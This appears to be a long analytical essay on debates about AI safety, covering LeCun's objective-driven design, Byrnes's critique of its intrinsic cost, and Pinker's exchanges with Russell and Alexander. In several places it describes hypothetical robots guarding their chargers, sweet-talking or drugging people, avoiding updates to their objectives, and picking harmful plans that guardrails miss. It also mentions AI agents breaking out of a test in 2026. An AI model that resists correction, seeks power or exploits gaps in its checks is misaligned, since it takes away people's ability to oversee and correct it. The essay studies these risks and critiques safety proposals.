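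In September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, a reporter asked Tyson about whistleblowers who feared that AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. TMZ's *Neil deGrasse Tyson Says Not All A.I. Is Bad* (2026) paraphrases his reply as a plea not to "pull the plug on A.I." because of that risk. Tyson was advising against abandoning the technology, which is a separate issue from whether we could switch off a dangerous system. He again called for guardrails at AI's "edge" and for leaders to prevent mutual assured destruction.

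Tyson still hopes that people will notice the danger in time, but he now hopes they will do so before anyone builds the machine, which is also when Swoboda and colleagues think the chances are best. At the debate he said he was confident that people would come to the table as the dangers became "more and more real." But a dangerous ability in a new model may not show until a company has already trained it, whereas Cold War governments could photograph each other's missile silos.

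## Did the promise of safe objectives become a testable proposal?

If engineers could give machines safe objectives from the start, people would rarely need the off switch. In the 2019 debate, LeCun said only foolish or incompetent people would leave out safeguards, but he didn't explain what a safeguard would look like inside a machine. In 2022 he published a design that has a place for them.

### How the 2022 design chooses an action

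In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) sketches a six-part design for a machine that would learn how the world works largely by watching it, as babies do, and then plan its actions. He calls the document a position paper, and most of it is about making machines more capable.

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- The *world model* predicts how that state would change if the machine took certain actions.
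- The *cost module* gives any present or predicted state a single number, which LeCun compares to discomfort.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions.
- The short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other parts to suit the task.

Suppose a household robot has to carry hot soup to the table, and a toddler is sitting in its path. The actor proposes walking straight ahead. The world model predicts that the robot will trip over the child, and the cost module gives that outcome a high number. The actor tries other routes until it can't find one with a lower number. The robot then takes the first step, looks again and repeats the process. Control engineers have long used this kind of planning, but in LeCun's version the machine would learn its world model and part of its cost module.

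The cost of a state *s* has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost, a weighted sum of hard-wired terms. LeCun's examples for a robot include pain, a low battery and extreme heat, along with social terms such as enjoying people's company and finding their pain unpleasant. TC is the trainable cost, or *critic*, a weighted sum of terms that the machine learns. It mainly predicts the later intrinsic cost. If a robot is in a distant field with a half-empty battery, the battery doesn't yet raise the intrinsic cost, but a good critic will have learned that such situations tend to raise it later. The robot adds up C over the states it predicts and looks for the actions that minimize the total.

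A safeguard in this design is one more term in the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a company summary published four months before the paper, lists "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as a source of discomfort. This defends LeCun's 2019 answer to Russell by supplying the mechanism that answer lacked. Before moving, the robot would compare its plans by a cost that includes harm to people.

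Some actions would skip the comparison, though. Planning is slow, so LeCun wants the robot to turn practiced plans into reflexes. It would plan the same kind of task many times and train a simpler module to imitate the results. The reflex uses neither the world model nor the cost, so a guardrail affects it only through the plans used in training, and those plans may not have included a toddler on the floor. Engineers could require the robot to plan whenever people are nearby, but that would slow it down in the places where people want to use it.

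### Can anyone correct a hard-wired cost?

In 2019 LeCun insisted that people must be able to update a machine's objectives whenever bad effects appear. In 2022 he wrote that the intrinsic cost must be "immutable and not subject to learning (nor to external modifications)" to prevent an "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors."

Each requirement makes sense by itself, but it is hard to meet both. A guardrail offers little protection if the robot can learn its way out of it, and if nobody can alter the guardrail, nobody can fix a mistake in it.

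The critic looks like the obvious way to reconcile them, since people can go on training it. In the simplest version LeCun describes, training makes the following quantity as small as possible, where τ is a past moment and δ is a delay:

‖IC(s at time τ + δ) − TC(s at time τ)‖²

The critic is trained to minimize the squared gap between its prediction and the intrinsic cost that followed. If the engineers forgot about pets, and the hard-wired terms give a scalded cat a cost of 0, a perfectly trained critic will predict 0 for every situation that ends with a scalded cat. More training won't help, because the critic learns to predict the intrinsic cost, including the engineers' mistake.

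LeCun also describes how the machine could watch expert teachers, work out what objective they seem to be pursuing, and add it to the critic as a further term. This resembles the education of children that he mentioned in 2019, and people could use it to teach the robot about cats. But because the new term would be learned, it would lack the protection against drift that was LeCun's reason for hard-wiring the others, and the robot's next owner could teach it something else.

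The hard-wired terms are also less fixed than they sound, because the configurator sets their weights. LeCun warned that adjusting the intrinsic cost in complex ways could make the machine's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails," and he suggested that simple reweighting might be appropriate for them. But simple reweighting could still turn a guardrail off by setting its weight to zero, even though the term itself would not change. A minimum weight seems an easy fix. Engineers would have more trouble checking the configurator itself, which LeCun called the "most mysterious" part of the proposal. He left open how it would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

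On a more generous reading, the intrinsic cost is immutable only while the robot is running, and engineers can rewrite it between versions. This reading would make the two positions consistent, though it fits poorly with the wording about external modifications. It would also bring back the off-switch problem, because a robot that plans to keep its present costs low has a reason to avoid an update that would make it pursue something else.

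LeCun's position had changed from objectives that people can quickly correct to a fixed core with teachable parts around it. In the paper, he did not mention his earlier view or explain why he changed it.

### Byrnes's rebuttal

In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) accepts much of LeCun's design and asks what engineers should put in the intrinsic cost. He is an unusually well-placed critic because he shares many of LeCun's assumptions about brain-like AI.

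Byrnes first applies Russell's argument about subgoals to three terms that LeCun suggested: hunger, pain and curiosity. A robot that avoids "hunger" has a reason to guard against people not recharging it. It could sweet-talk them, or arrange to recharge itself without anyone's permission. People might also cause it pain or give it nothing interesting to do, and more control over its situation would help it prevent both.

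One possible fix is to delete those terms. Byrnes replies that the machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and that useful aims such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentive. Another is to treat the machine well, since many people who feel hunger and pain are still good colleagues. Byrnes answers that people also have a built-in concern for others, and that sociopaths feel hunger and pain too but don't become kind when treated kindly.

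The second step is about the terms that are supposed to supply this concern. LeCun mentions feeling good "when perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy," and a few similar drives. Byrnes says nobody knows how to write these drives as code, though he thinks the relevant part of the human brain might amount to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand.

For the third step, he has to guess how LeCun would write the terms. He imagines people watching video from the robot's cameras and rating each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy and whether a human is in pain. Engineers would then train a network to predict the ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

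He then imagines a robot that straps people to beds and keeps them on morphine and heroin drips until they deliriously thank it. The robot has company, praise and joyful humans, and nobody is in pain. If the robot adds the four pleasant scores and subtracts the pain score, the scene gets 39 points (four tens minus a one), the highest possible total. A family dinner where one child sulks and another burns her tongue might get 25.

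Byrnes uses the scene as an illustration, not a prediction, of what can happen when a learned score is applied to situations unlike the ones people rated. The score may be wrong there, and so may the critic, which has to estimate the future cost of plans nobody has tried. The planner makes both problems worse because it searches for plans that get a low cost, so it will tend to find the ones where the score or the critic is mistaken.

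### When the guardrail reads zero

A small example shows why a strong guardrail may not help. Suppose engineers tell a robot to minimize

total cost = task cost + 100 × guardrail cost

and somebody asks it to get rid of a bad smell in the kitchen. The guardrail measures collisions, burns and sharp objects near people. The engineers did not think of gases.

| Plan | Task cost | Actual harm | Guardrail cost | Total cost |
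|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: Open the windows and scrub the drain | 4 | None | 0 | 4 |
| Y: Pour bleach and an acidic cleaner down the drain | 1 | Chlorine gas injures the family | 0 | 1 |

The robot picks Y. It has no hostility toward the family, and it hasn't broken any rule that the engineers gave it.

The robot would have chosen X if the guardrail had given Y a reading above 0.03. A reading of 0.05, for example, would have raised Y's total to 6. The weight of 100 works very well for harm that the guardrail detects, but even a weight of a million wouldn't help with harm it misses, because the weight is multiplied by a reading of zero. A strict rule against any plan with a guardrail reading above zero would also let Y through.

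Numbers can also illustrate Byrnes's point about search. Suppose a much better guardrail catches 999 of every 1,000 harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If the robot considers 10 harmful plans that score better than the best safe one, the chance that at least one gets past the guardrail is about 1 percent. The chance rises to 63 percent with 1,000 such plans and to nearly 100 percent with 10,000. A robot that is better at thinking of plans therefore needs a better guardrail. Real mistakes would not be independent, so the exact percentages mean little, but the chance would still rise as the robot searched more widely.

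LeCun has a reasonable answer to the kitchen example. Engineers could run the planner in a simulated house, notice the gas and add a term for it to the objective before the robot went on sale. They could do the same for a great many household accidents. The method works only if the simulation includes the harm and somebody recognizes it. A chemist would recognize chlorine, but there may be no expert who could recognize the harm in a plan that uses a technology the machine has just invented.

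### How strong is the rebuttal?

One commenter objected that Byrnes had misread the design, because the intrinsic cost would take its input from the machine's internal description of the world, not from raw video. The commenter was right about the paper. Byrnes conceded that his score might then generalize better, but he pointed out that the internal description keeps changing as the machine learns, while the intrinsic cost must stay the same. For example, a fixed rule to keep the seventh number in that description above 2 would protect people only as long as that number still represented the distance to the nearest person.

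The design also has an advantage that Byrnes himself described in the comments. An engineer knows which part is the world model and which is the critic, where each is stored, and how each changes. This allows interventions that would be hard in a system without separate parts.

Byrnes goes too far in the comments on his post, where he says that LeCun's vague proposal "will almost definitely lead to AIs that want to kill us." In the post itself, he concludes that the machine would probably have weird and unpredictable motivations, and that there is no strong reason to expect it to be safe. His argument about gaps in a learned score supports that conclusion much better than it supports the comment. A machine with unpredictable motives might be dangerous, or, in another of his examples, it might sit in a corner playing a video that happens to get a falsely good score.

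Byrnes anticipated the objection that every part of LeCun's paper is sketchy, so it is unfair to single out the intrinsic cost. He compares the proposal to a plan for bioengineering a new intelligent species in which a few vague sentences explain how to make the species care about people. He thinks researchers should stop work on such a plan until they have solved that part, because they might otherwise learn how to build the species before they learn how to make it friendly, if they ever do. LeCun usually replies to such demands that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. That reply is weaker since his 2022 paper, which describes a design in enough detail for Byrnes to find specific faults.

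Byrnes asked LeCun to explain what he had meant by the social terms and to say publicly whether the problem was worth researchers' time. The comments under the post contain no apparent reply from LeCun. Without evidence that he read the post, we can't conclude that he later repeated his position despite knowing Byrnes's objections. LeCun did know about Russell's 2019 objection that laws have gaps, because he argued with Russell about it.

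### Suggested repairs

Other people tried to fix the design. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), a post that began as comments on Byrnes's, refers to LeCun's layered world model, which he calls H-JEPA. It proposes an "Altruism Controller" that would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from helping people and how much from gaining power, resources or information. The right balance depends on the level of planning. A robot can open a cabinet just to learn where the knife is, but its plan for the whole day should mostly be about the people it serves. If a plan relied unusually heavily on gaining power, resources or information, or if the situation was entirely new, the controller would make the robot reconsider the plan.

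The controller might catch a robot that was hoarding batteries. It would be less useful against the drips, because that plan scores extremely high on the robot's own measure of kindness. It might also miss the bleach plan, since the robot chooses that plan only to finish a chore. The controller's other trigger, an unfamiliar situation, is more promising. Byrnes had considered a similar idea, a penalty that keeps the machine close to what it knows. He saw "a kernel of a promising research direction" in it but thought the obvious versions would cripple the machine's ability to learn and invent.

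The post also suggests adding parts to the critic that judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science, psychology and other fields, though it admits that people disagree about those standards. A reply set the disagreement aside by supposing that only one opinionated person, Alice, mattered, but its writer still had no idea what code to write.

The post acknowledges that neither repair is guaranteed to work. If the robot can tamper with itself, "all bets are off," and that includes the intrinsic cost. One of Byrnes's commenters thought the robot might not even need to tamper with the cost module, because it could arrange not to see the results of its actions, much as a manager asks not to receive certain reports.

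### The fallback of 2023

In the spring of 2023 LeCun argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. LeCun compared controlling AI to controlling corporations through the law, as he had in 2019. Yudkowsky answered that corporations are a poor guide to superhuman intelligence because people's intelligence doesn't combine very well in a group. He wasn't sure that all of Meta's employees together exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance. LeCun then accused Yudkowsky of frightening teenagers, and Yudkowsky brought up Facebook's effect on teenage depression.

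Around the same time, LeCun called it preposterous that intelligent systems would inevitably want to take over or would "destroy humanity through negligence." He wrote that somebody would have to build them for that purpose, and that "we will obviously design them to not do so." He was restating a claim from 2019, which Russell had already answered with the example of fossil-fuel companies. The claim is also an odd answer to the concern about negligence, which is usually unintended.

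LeCun then wrote that until there was a "semi credible design," the participants were discussing the sex of angels. This repeats his 2019 remark almost word for word, although he had published a paper with a design of his own in the meantime. He also made a new point, that at worst engineers would fail to find a good way to make such systems safe, and "we won't deploy them." If his paper was only a vision and not yet a credible design, as he could fairly say, it is hard to see how he could know that engineers would "obviously" make the finished machine safe.

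The second half revises LeCun's argument, which no longer depends on engineers succeeding, because he thinks they will hold the machine back if they fail. This position is more careful and more plausible, but it still requires people to notice that they have failed. The robot with the bleach would have passed any test that used the same guardrail to check its plans. The position also requires every developer to show the same restraint. And a machine can do damage before anyone deploys it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of a test in 2026.

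That spring, LeCun also wrote in a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton believed AI would kill everyone "with any significant probability." Aaronson replied that Bengio had just signed the open letter calling for a pause, and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable." Those two facts did not necessarily contradict LeCun's claim, since neither man had given a number, but the estimate Hinton gave later did.

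### Guardrails as instincts

LeCun went on to promote the 2022 approach in talks. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes one he gave in Paris while still at Meta, in which he called for systems that plan their actions "so as to fulfill an objective." He came to call this "objective-driven AI."

LeCun applied it to safety in August 2025, after Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that people could not keep superintelligent machines subservient forever. Hinton wanted researchers to give the machines something like a mother's concern for her baby, because a baby is a rare example of a less intelligent being that can steer a more intelligent one. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had advocated for years. His guardrails would include empathy, subservience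 to humans, and many simple rules, such as "Don't run people over" and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun compared these guardrails to the instincts that evolution hard-wired into animals, including the instinct to look after offspring. He had earlier argued that machines would be safe because evolution never gave them a drive to dominate. Now he wanted engineers to give them a drive to protect, which a machine without any instincts would also lack.

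LeCun and Hinton agree on this much, but the phrase "a simplified version" leaves out a disagreement. The first guardrail in LeCun's examples is subservience, which Hinton thinks will fail once machines are smarter than people.

The knife rule is the most convincing part of LeCun's answer. A programmer could write a first version today, because a robot can measure how fast its arm is moving, how far away the nearest person is and whether it is holding a blade. A world model could predict all of these a second or two ahead. The rule would need exceptions for a robot that assists a surgeon, but those are ordinary engineering problems. For empathy and subservience, nobody knows what to measure, which was Byrnes's complaint about the social terms in 2022. Subservience also requires deciding whose orders count and what the robot should do when an order would hurt somebody.

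Many simple rules might make a household robot very safe but do little about a machine that could threaten humanity, because it could choose from countless plans that don't involve knives or cars. Russell had already pointed out such gaps in 2019. In The Decoder's account, LeCun lists more guardrails but doesn't explain how they would prevent harmful plans the list leaves out. This looks like a restatement of his position, but a short news summary of a LinkedIn post isn't enough to establish that.

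### Fine-tuning and jets in Seoul

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build the kind of machine he had described. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. He is still some way from having such a machine. In June he told a Paris conference that he hoped for systems that "can anticipate the outcome of their own actions," but added, "It's not going to happen next year."

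On October 12, 2026, he spoke about safety at an event in Seoul, and two news reports give rather different impressions of what he said. According to 박 in the Korean outlet iNews24, he said that AI development is safer than building jets if there are proper standards, and that developers can fine-tune language models (train finished models further to adjust their behavior) so that they don't give dangerous answers. The Chinese finance site JRJ (2026), in *图灵奖得主杨立昆*, reports that he acknowledged that users can get around language models' safety limits with certain prompts, and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain these models completely.

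The two statements are compatible, since fine-tuning may stop most dangerous answers and still fail against a determined user. But readers of the Korean report would think LeCun considers today's models easy to make safe, while readers of the Chinese report would think he wants to replace them partly because they aren't easy to make safe. Both reporters were condensing a talk, possibly through an interpreter, so they may be as responsible for the difference as LeCun is.

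In the Chinese report, LeCun also said that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act. He admitted that this would not be simple, but insisted that engineers could solve the problem. He attributed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms to weak security expertise and faulty sandboxes, much as he had explained the Hugging Face break-in. He thought AI might favor defenders in the long run, since they usually have more resources and can share information more openly.

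LeCun's admission that building in safeguards is hard, even with the right design, revises his 2019 claim that only incompetent people would fail to do it. His conclusion is the same, and many hard engineering problems have turned out to be solvable. Still, the admission comes close to what Byrnes had asked of him in 2023, which was to say that the problem deserved researchers' attention.

The jet comparison depends on the words "proper standards." Aviation regulators know what a crash is, and they can test an engine until it breaks. There is no comparable test yet for whether a machine's guardrails cover the plans it will generate in the future. A guardrail that judges predicted states can only be as good as the predictions, and by LeCun's own account much of the technology is still missing. The Korea Times's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that at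 the same event he called the real world far less predictable than language and said that robots still can't do what a ten-year-old can.

LeCun now offers one reassurance about present systems and another about future ones. Language models are hard to constrain but, as Alliancy reported in September, he considers them too limited to endanger humanity. Future machines might be capable enough, but he says they will have guardrails that check every plan. Nobody has yet written the most important terms of that design.

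### What a test would involve

AMI Labs says it wants to build systems that "are controllable and safe," according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Nobody can test this goal until someone defines "controllable" and "safe." The 2022 design makes a definition possible because it specifies where the safeguards would go.

A developer could publish the guardrail terms, their weights and the limits on the configurator. Outsiders could then search a simulated house for plans that score well but that any sensible person would call harmful, like the one with the bleach. Finding fewer such plans after each round of corrections, even as the planner became more capable, would be evidence for LeCun's view that engineers can keep up, while finding more would be evidence for Russell and Byrnes's view that they can't.

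A second test could address Byrnes's first step. Testers would penalize a simulated robot for having a low battery, tell it that its owner may not recharge it, and see whether it starts to guard the charger. They could then add the subservience term and see whether the robot stops guarding it, and whether it still stops once it has found a plan that the term doesn't cover. None of this requires a machine as intelligent as a person, so the "sex of angels" objection is no reason to delay it.

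## How did Pinker, Etzioni, Ng, Mitchell and Brooks treat replies to them?

Of the five, Steven Pinker has the fullest record of replies to his critics. He has answered them in an email, a podcast and several essays. He argued with Stuart Russell about AI risk for about forty minutes in 2020 and exchanged open letters with the blogger Scott Alexander in 2026.

### Pinker's book and its first critics

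Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* came out in February 2018 with a chapter on existential threats. Besides the arguments he adapted for *Popular Science*, he claimed that warnings of doom do harm, because people who think humanity is finished stop trying to solve its problems. He made the same complaint in an op-ed about "moaning about doom." In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) replied that he couldn't see how a small number of people working on alignment could be a serious problem. That answers a complaint about research, but Pinker was also complaining about what the public hears, and even a small group can frighten many people.

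Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, attacked the book in *Salon* in January 2019 and had also written a 35-page critique of the chapter. Torres accused Pinker of using quotations from people who did not share his views, and objected that Pinker had listed Russell among experts who dismiss the threat from AI. The biologist Jerry Coyne asked Pinker for a response and posted it on his website, Why Evolution Is True.

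Pinker addressed AI first in his email. He criticized Torres for appealing to authority, then wrote that most AI researchers dismiss the threat. He acknowledged that Russell worries about "poorly designed" systems, but said that in the same article Russell sees "reasons for optimism" and lists five ways people will manage the risks. Pinker took these as reasons the fears were misconceived in the first place.

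Torres was right about the list. Someone who describes ways to make AI safe is optimistic about AI, but hasn't said that it is harmless.

Pinker's other answer was better. He accused people who fear AI of a "two-step" in which they imagine a technology without obvious safeguards, then announce that it must have safeguards. Nobody would build a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips, he wrote, and "even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." If ordinary engineering already supplies the safeguards missing from a disaster story, engineers learn nothing from the story. But this answer fails if nobody knows how to make those safeguards, and the Cuisinart doesn't show that anyone does, because its guard is only a piece of plastic.

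In the email, Pinker defended the safe-objectives argument but did not discuss whether a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal.

A reader of *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* on the Effective Altruism Forum called it excellent on common fallacies, but not charitable or warm enough to work as public communication. The reader thought Pinker would be open to a more balanced discussion if it began well, and Pinker had one the following year.

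### Forty minutes with Russell

In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), an edited podcast transcript, Pinker was the first to discuss the risk and set out nearly his whole case. He said that in many discussions one could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and the sentence would read the same. He also warned that multiplying a tiny probability by the loss of all future generations can justify any precaution, even against the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils."

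Russell asked whether Pinker would want a discussion first if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year breeding the gerbils. Pinker replied that the money was not going into machines that could kidnap people for cancer experiments. He treated Russell's other main objections as follows.

| Russell's objection | Pinker's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No serious thinker about existential risk believes the problem is a will to dominate. | None | No answer |
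| People can call humans smarter than chimpanzees without assuming a single scale of intelligence. | The comparison assumes that smarter systems will compete with us. | Change of ground, to dominance |
| Several goals amount to one ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will leave things out. | At first, that the scare stories all involve a single goal. Later, that people should build tools for specific problems. | Restatement, then revision |
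| Testing can't cover everything a powerful system might do. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of examples and missed an arithmetic bug. | The complexity that defeats the testers would also defeat the machine. | Defense |
| The fossil-fuel industry already acts like a superintelligence with a badly chosen objective. | People like energy, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. | Defense |
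| A safety culture consists of people describing failures in advance. | He agreed, but thought these failures too far-fetched to count. | Partial concession |

Pinker made a partial concession, saying, "perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community." He added that perhaps researchers did need warning about the absurdity of building a machine that pursues one goal without limit. He had said in 2018 that only a moron would build one.

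Pinker's reply about testing was new and deserved a longer discussion. Russell had argued that nobody can simulate the whole world to find out what a machine will do in it. Pinker answered that the machine can't simulate the whole world either, because people react unpredictably and a machine can learn about physical things only as fast as experiments allow. This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine foresees everything and every plan works. It is less reassuring about stories in which the machine needs only one plan to work, since people would have to guard against all of them.

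Russell and Pinker disagreed less about fossil fuels than they seemed to. Russell said the companies pursued profit and ignored the damage. Pinker said they didn't have to pay for the damage, which is one way it can be left out of a company's objective. They did disagree about whether the industry had "outwitted" anybody, and Pinker had a point, since the industry's customers wanted the fuel.

Near the end, Russell recounted his answer to LeCun's claim that only stupid people would deploy a bad objective. Russell had asked him about maximizing clicks, and LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing so years ago because clicks were the incorrect objective. Pinker had already made his closing statement, so his lack of an answer is not evidence of how he treats replies.

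### Why three goals can act like one

Pinker argued several times that no sensible machine has a single goal. A car, for example, has brakes, a steering wheel and a catalytic converter as well as an engine. Russell called the number of goals a "red herring."

Suppose a hospital's booking system has three goals: short waits, low costs and few missed appointments. It gives every possible timetable up to 10 points for each goal and adds them up. An ordinary timetable gets 6 + 6 + 6 = 18. Another books all the retired patients at four in the morning, when the scanners are free and the patients have no other plans. It gets 9 + 9 + 7 = 25, so the system chooses it. Although the system has three goals, it still ranks timetables by one total, which doesn't account for patients' sleep.

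The hospital can add sleep as a fourth goal, but it may still have left out others. Russell thought people would always forget something, because their lists of values cover only what they already argue about. Nobody lists the color of the sky, since nobody can change it, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

Pinker could fairly answer that patients would complain by breakfast and the hospital would fix the timetable. The off-switch argument is about whether people could fix a more powerful system in time.

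Pinker first responded to Russell's point by repeating that the frightening examples all involve one goal. They do, but Russell had just explained why that doesn't matter. Later in the conversation, Pinker accepted that there was a problem with a system that ranks possible futures and may pursue the best one by any means. He recommended building tools that solve specific problems instead, and said people should not give power to a general goal-driven system.

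This revision improved his argument and moved him closer to Russell, who also wanted engineers to abandon the usual design. But under the revised argument, people are safe only as long as companies make only tools, and by 2026 several were selling agents that carry out long, open-ended tasks.

Russell conceded in turn that he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either restrict further development or find a way to prove that a system was safe. This only weakly supports Pinker's decision to list him among the skeptics, because Russell was optimistic only in that he expected people to act on warnings. He thought they could do so only if somebody described the danger, so his optimism would be less justified if everyone took it as a reason to ignore the problem.

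### The bee and the iPhone

Pinker also argued against instrumental convergence, though he didn't use the term. He called it fallacious to argue that a machine must maximize its own survival "at all costs" because it can't achieve a goal if it doesn't exist. He gave two counterexamples: his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet, and a honeybee dies when it stings, because evolution has programmed it to protect its colony rather than itself.

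These examples refute the claim as he stated it, that every intelligent system must put its own survival first. Russell, however, claims that a capable machine will protect itself when doing so helps it reach its goal. The bee fits that claim rather well, since it gives up its life when its death serves the colony and otherwise flies away from danger. Russell's coffee robot would likewise sacrifice itself if that were the surest way to deliver the coffee.

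The iPhone is a better counterexample, because it is a complicated device with no tendency to preserve itself. But it doesn't make plans, so a skeptic who relies on it has to argue that future systems won't make plans either, which is another version of Pinker's advice to build tools.

Russell didn't answer either example. He repeated Steve Omohundro's argument that a machine with any finite list of goals will try to gain resources, then moved on to other topics.

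### Domination again, in 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Pinker took part in an email debate about GPT-3, an early language model. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2022) reports that Pinker was among those more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities. Pinker cited the idea that "an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination" as an example of muddled thinking.

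Some readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* were dismayed. One commenter loved Pinker's books but thought he had debated AI risk for years without showing familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another suggested that he might not have read about it.

They were wrong about that, since Pinker had summarized the subgoal argument on the podcast and argued against it. They could more accurately have complained that he was still describing the fear as one about a will to dominate two years after Russell told him, in 2020, that nobody serious was worried about that. His 2022 remark therefore restated his earlier view.

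In March 2023 Pinker said that discussions of AI's existential threat are "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and several other fields (Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). He thought his opponents start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

Long chains of argument deserve suspicion. If an argument has five steps and each is 80 percent likely given the ones before, the conclusion is only about 33 percent likely. But there may be more than one way to reach the same disaster. With three independent chains like that one, the chance that at least one holds is about 70 percent. The strength of Pinker's objection therefore depends on how many steps there are, how doubtful each one is and how many other routes exist, and the quoted passage is too general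 to settle any of these. It also gives Russell nothing specific to answer, and shifts the subject from what machines will do to how Pinker's critics think.

The political writer Richard Hanania published another email exchange with Pinker after writing an article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania suggested that arguments about *g*, the general factor behind IQ scores, had led people to imagine intelligence as a single scale for all animals and machines. He called Pinker one of the "smartest anti-doomers alive" and said that their conversations had shifted his own views. A friendly exchange like this can help someone develop an argument, but it doesn't test the argument much.

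### The open letters of 2026

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20 percent. In September 2026, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, he challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and, on September 26, published *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, subtitled "The dangers of AI are real, but doomerism may be counterproductive."

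According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, which drew on a report by The Decoder, Pinker admitted in the letter that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He also said he takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate constraints. He wanted careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Because IT Home was summarizing another outlet's summary, its account may omit some of Pinker's qualifications, but the admissions are probably real.

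Pinker's admission about language models concerns what machines can do, so it doesn't affect his arguments about danger. His admission about recklessness matters more, because it concedes a premise of the safe-objectives argument, that people won't hand power to an untested machine. In 2018 he thought the possibility that they would was too stupid to take seriously. In 2020 he allowed that he had "perhaps" expected too much common sense, and in 2026 he said that companies had behaved worse than he expected.

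This doesn't mean that Russell or Alexander persuaded him. Between the podcast and the letter, companies released many products, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Either would be a good reason to think less of the industry's judgment.

According to IT Home, Pinker still said that disaster scenarios such as the paperclip machine confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. That objection fits the example poorly, because Nick Bostrom's thought experiment describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. In 2020, Pinker had treated the two kinds of scenario separately, calling the desire to dominate a "will to power" and the paperclip case "collateral damage."

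Alexander replied soon afterward in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels. He then turned to the four arguments in Pinker's letter. The first was that believers in doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that increases from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. Pinker thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

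Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that he needs only the ordinary sense of the word. He cited research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which, by his account, one factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He added that researchers have found similar general factors in rats, primates and birds, and that Pinker himself has written in support of *g* in humans. Alexander thus used *g*, which Hanania had blamed for leading people astray, as evidence that those people were right.

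He also mentioned a 2017 spoof paper that "proves" machines can never be larger than humans, even though cruise ships already are. The paper argues that size has no single meaning, because a snake is long but not tall.

The cruise ship argument refutes the claim that nobody can sensibly call one system smarter than another, as Russell's argument about chimpanzees had in 2020. The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence than it might seem, because AI companies tend to train each new model on more data and with more computing power than the last, so its scores will rise together whether or not a single ability lies behind them. Neither argument answers Pinker's point about experiments, which he had already made to Russell. Even a machine that is brilliant at everything has to wait for mice to age before it can test a drug against aging. It could learn to break into computers without that wait,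 because it can run those experiments in seconds.

Alexander also accused Pinker of a run of bad forecasts. In 2022 Alexander had predicted that later GPT models would stop failing at simple arithmetic, and Pinker had guessed that the failures would continue. Alexander was right, and Pinker's admission in the letter fits that result. For 2023, Alexander quotes Pinker as writing of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially." Alexander treats this as the same mistake, but someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect substantial improvement.

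Pinker published a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on November 23. The subtitle describes it as explaining "the difference between AI safety and AI doom." Four days later he appeared on a podcast. Shermer (2026) introduces the episode in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* by asking, "Does greater intelligence come with a desire for power?"

He had made the same distinction between safety and doom in 2020, when he told Russell that the word "existential" didn't help with ordinary safety concerns. The distinction is more useful for deciding how frightened to be than for deciding what to fix, because the same mistake could cause a small accident or a very large one. The hospital's booking system and a far more powerful machine could both go wrong because somebody left something out of the objective.

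### Etzioni's warning signs

In 2016, Oren Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 of them answered. Allan Dafoe and Russell criticized the survey for asking about dates rather than danger.

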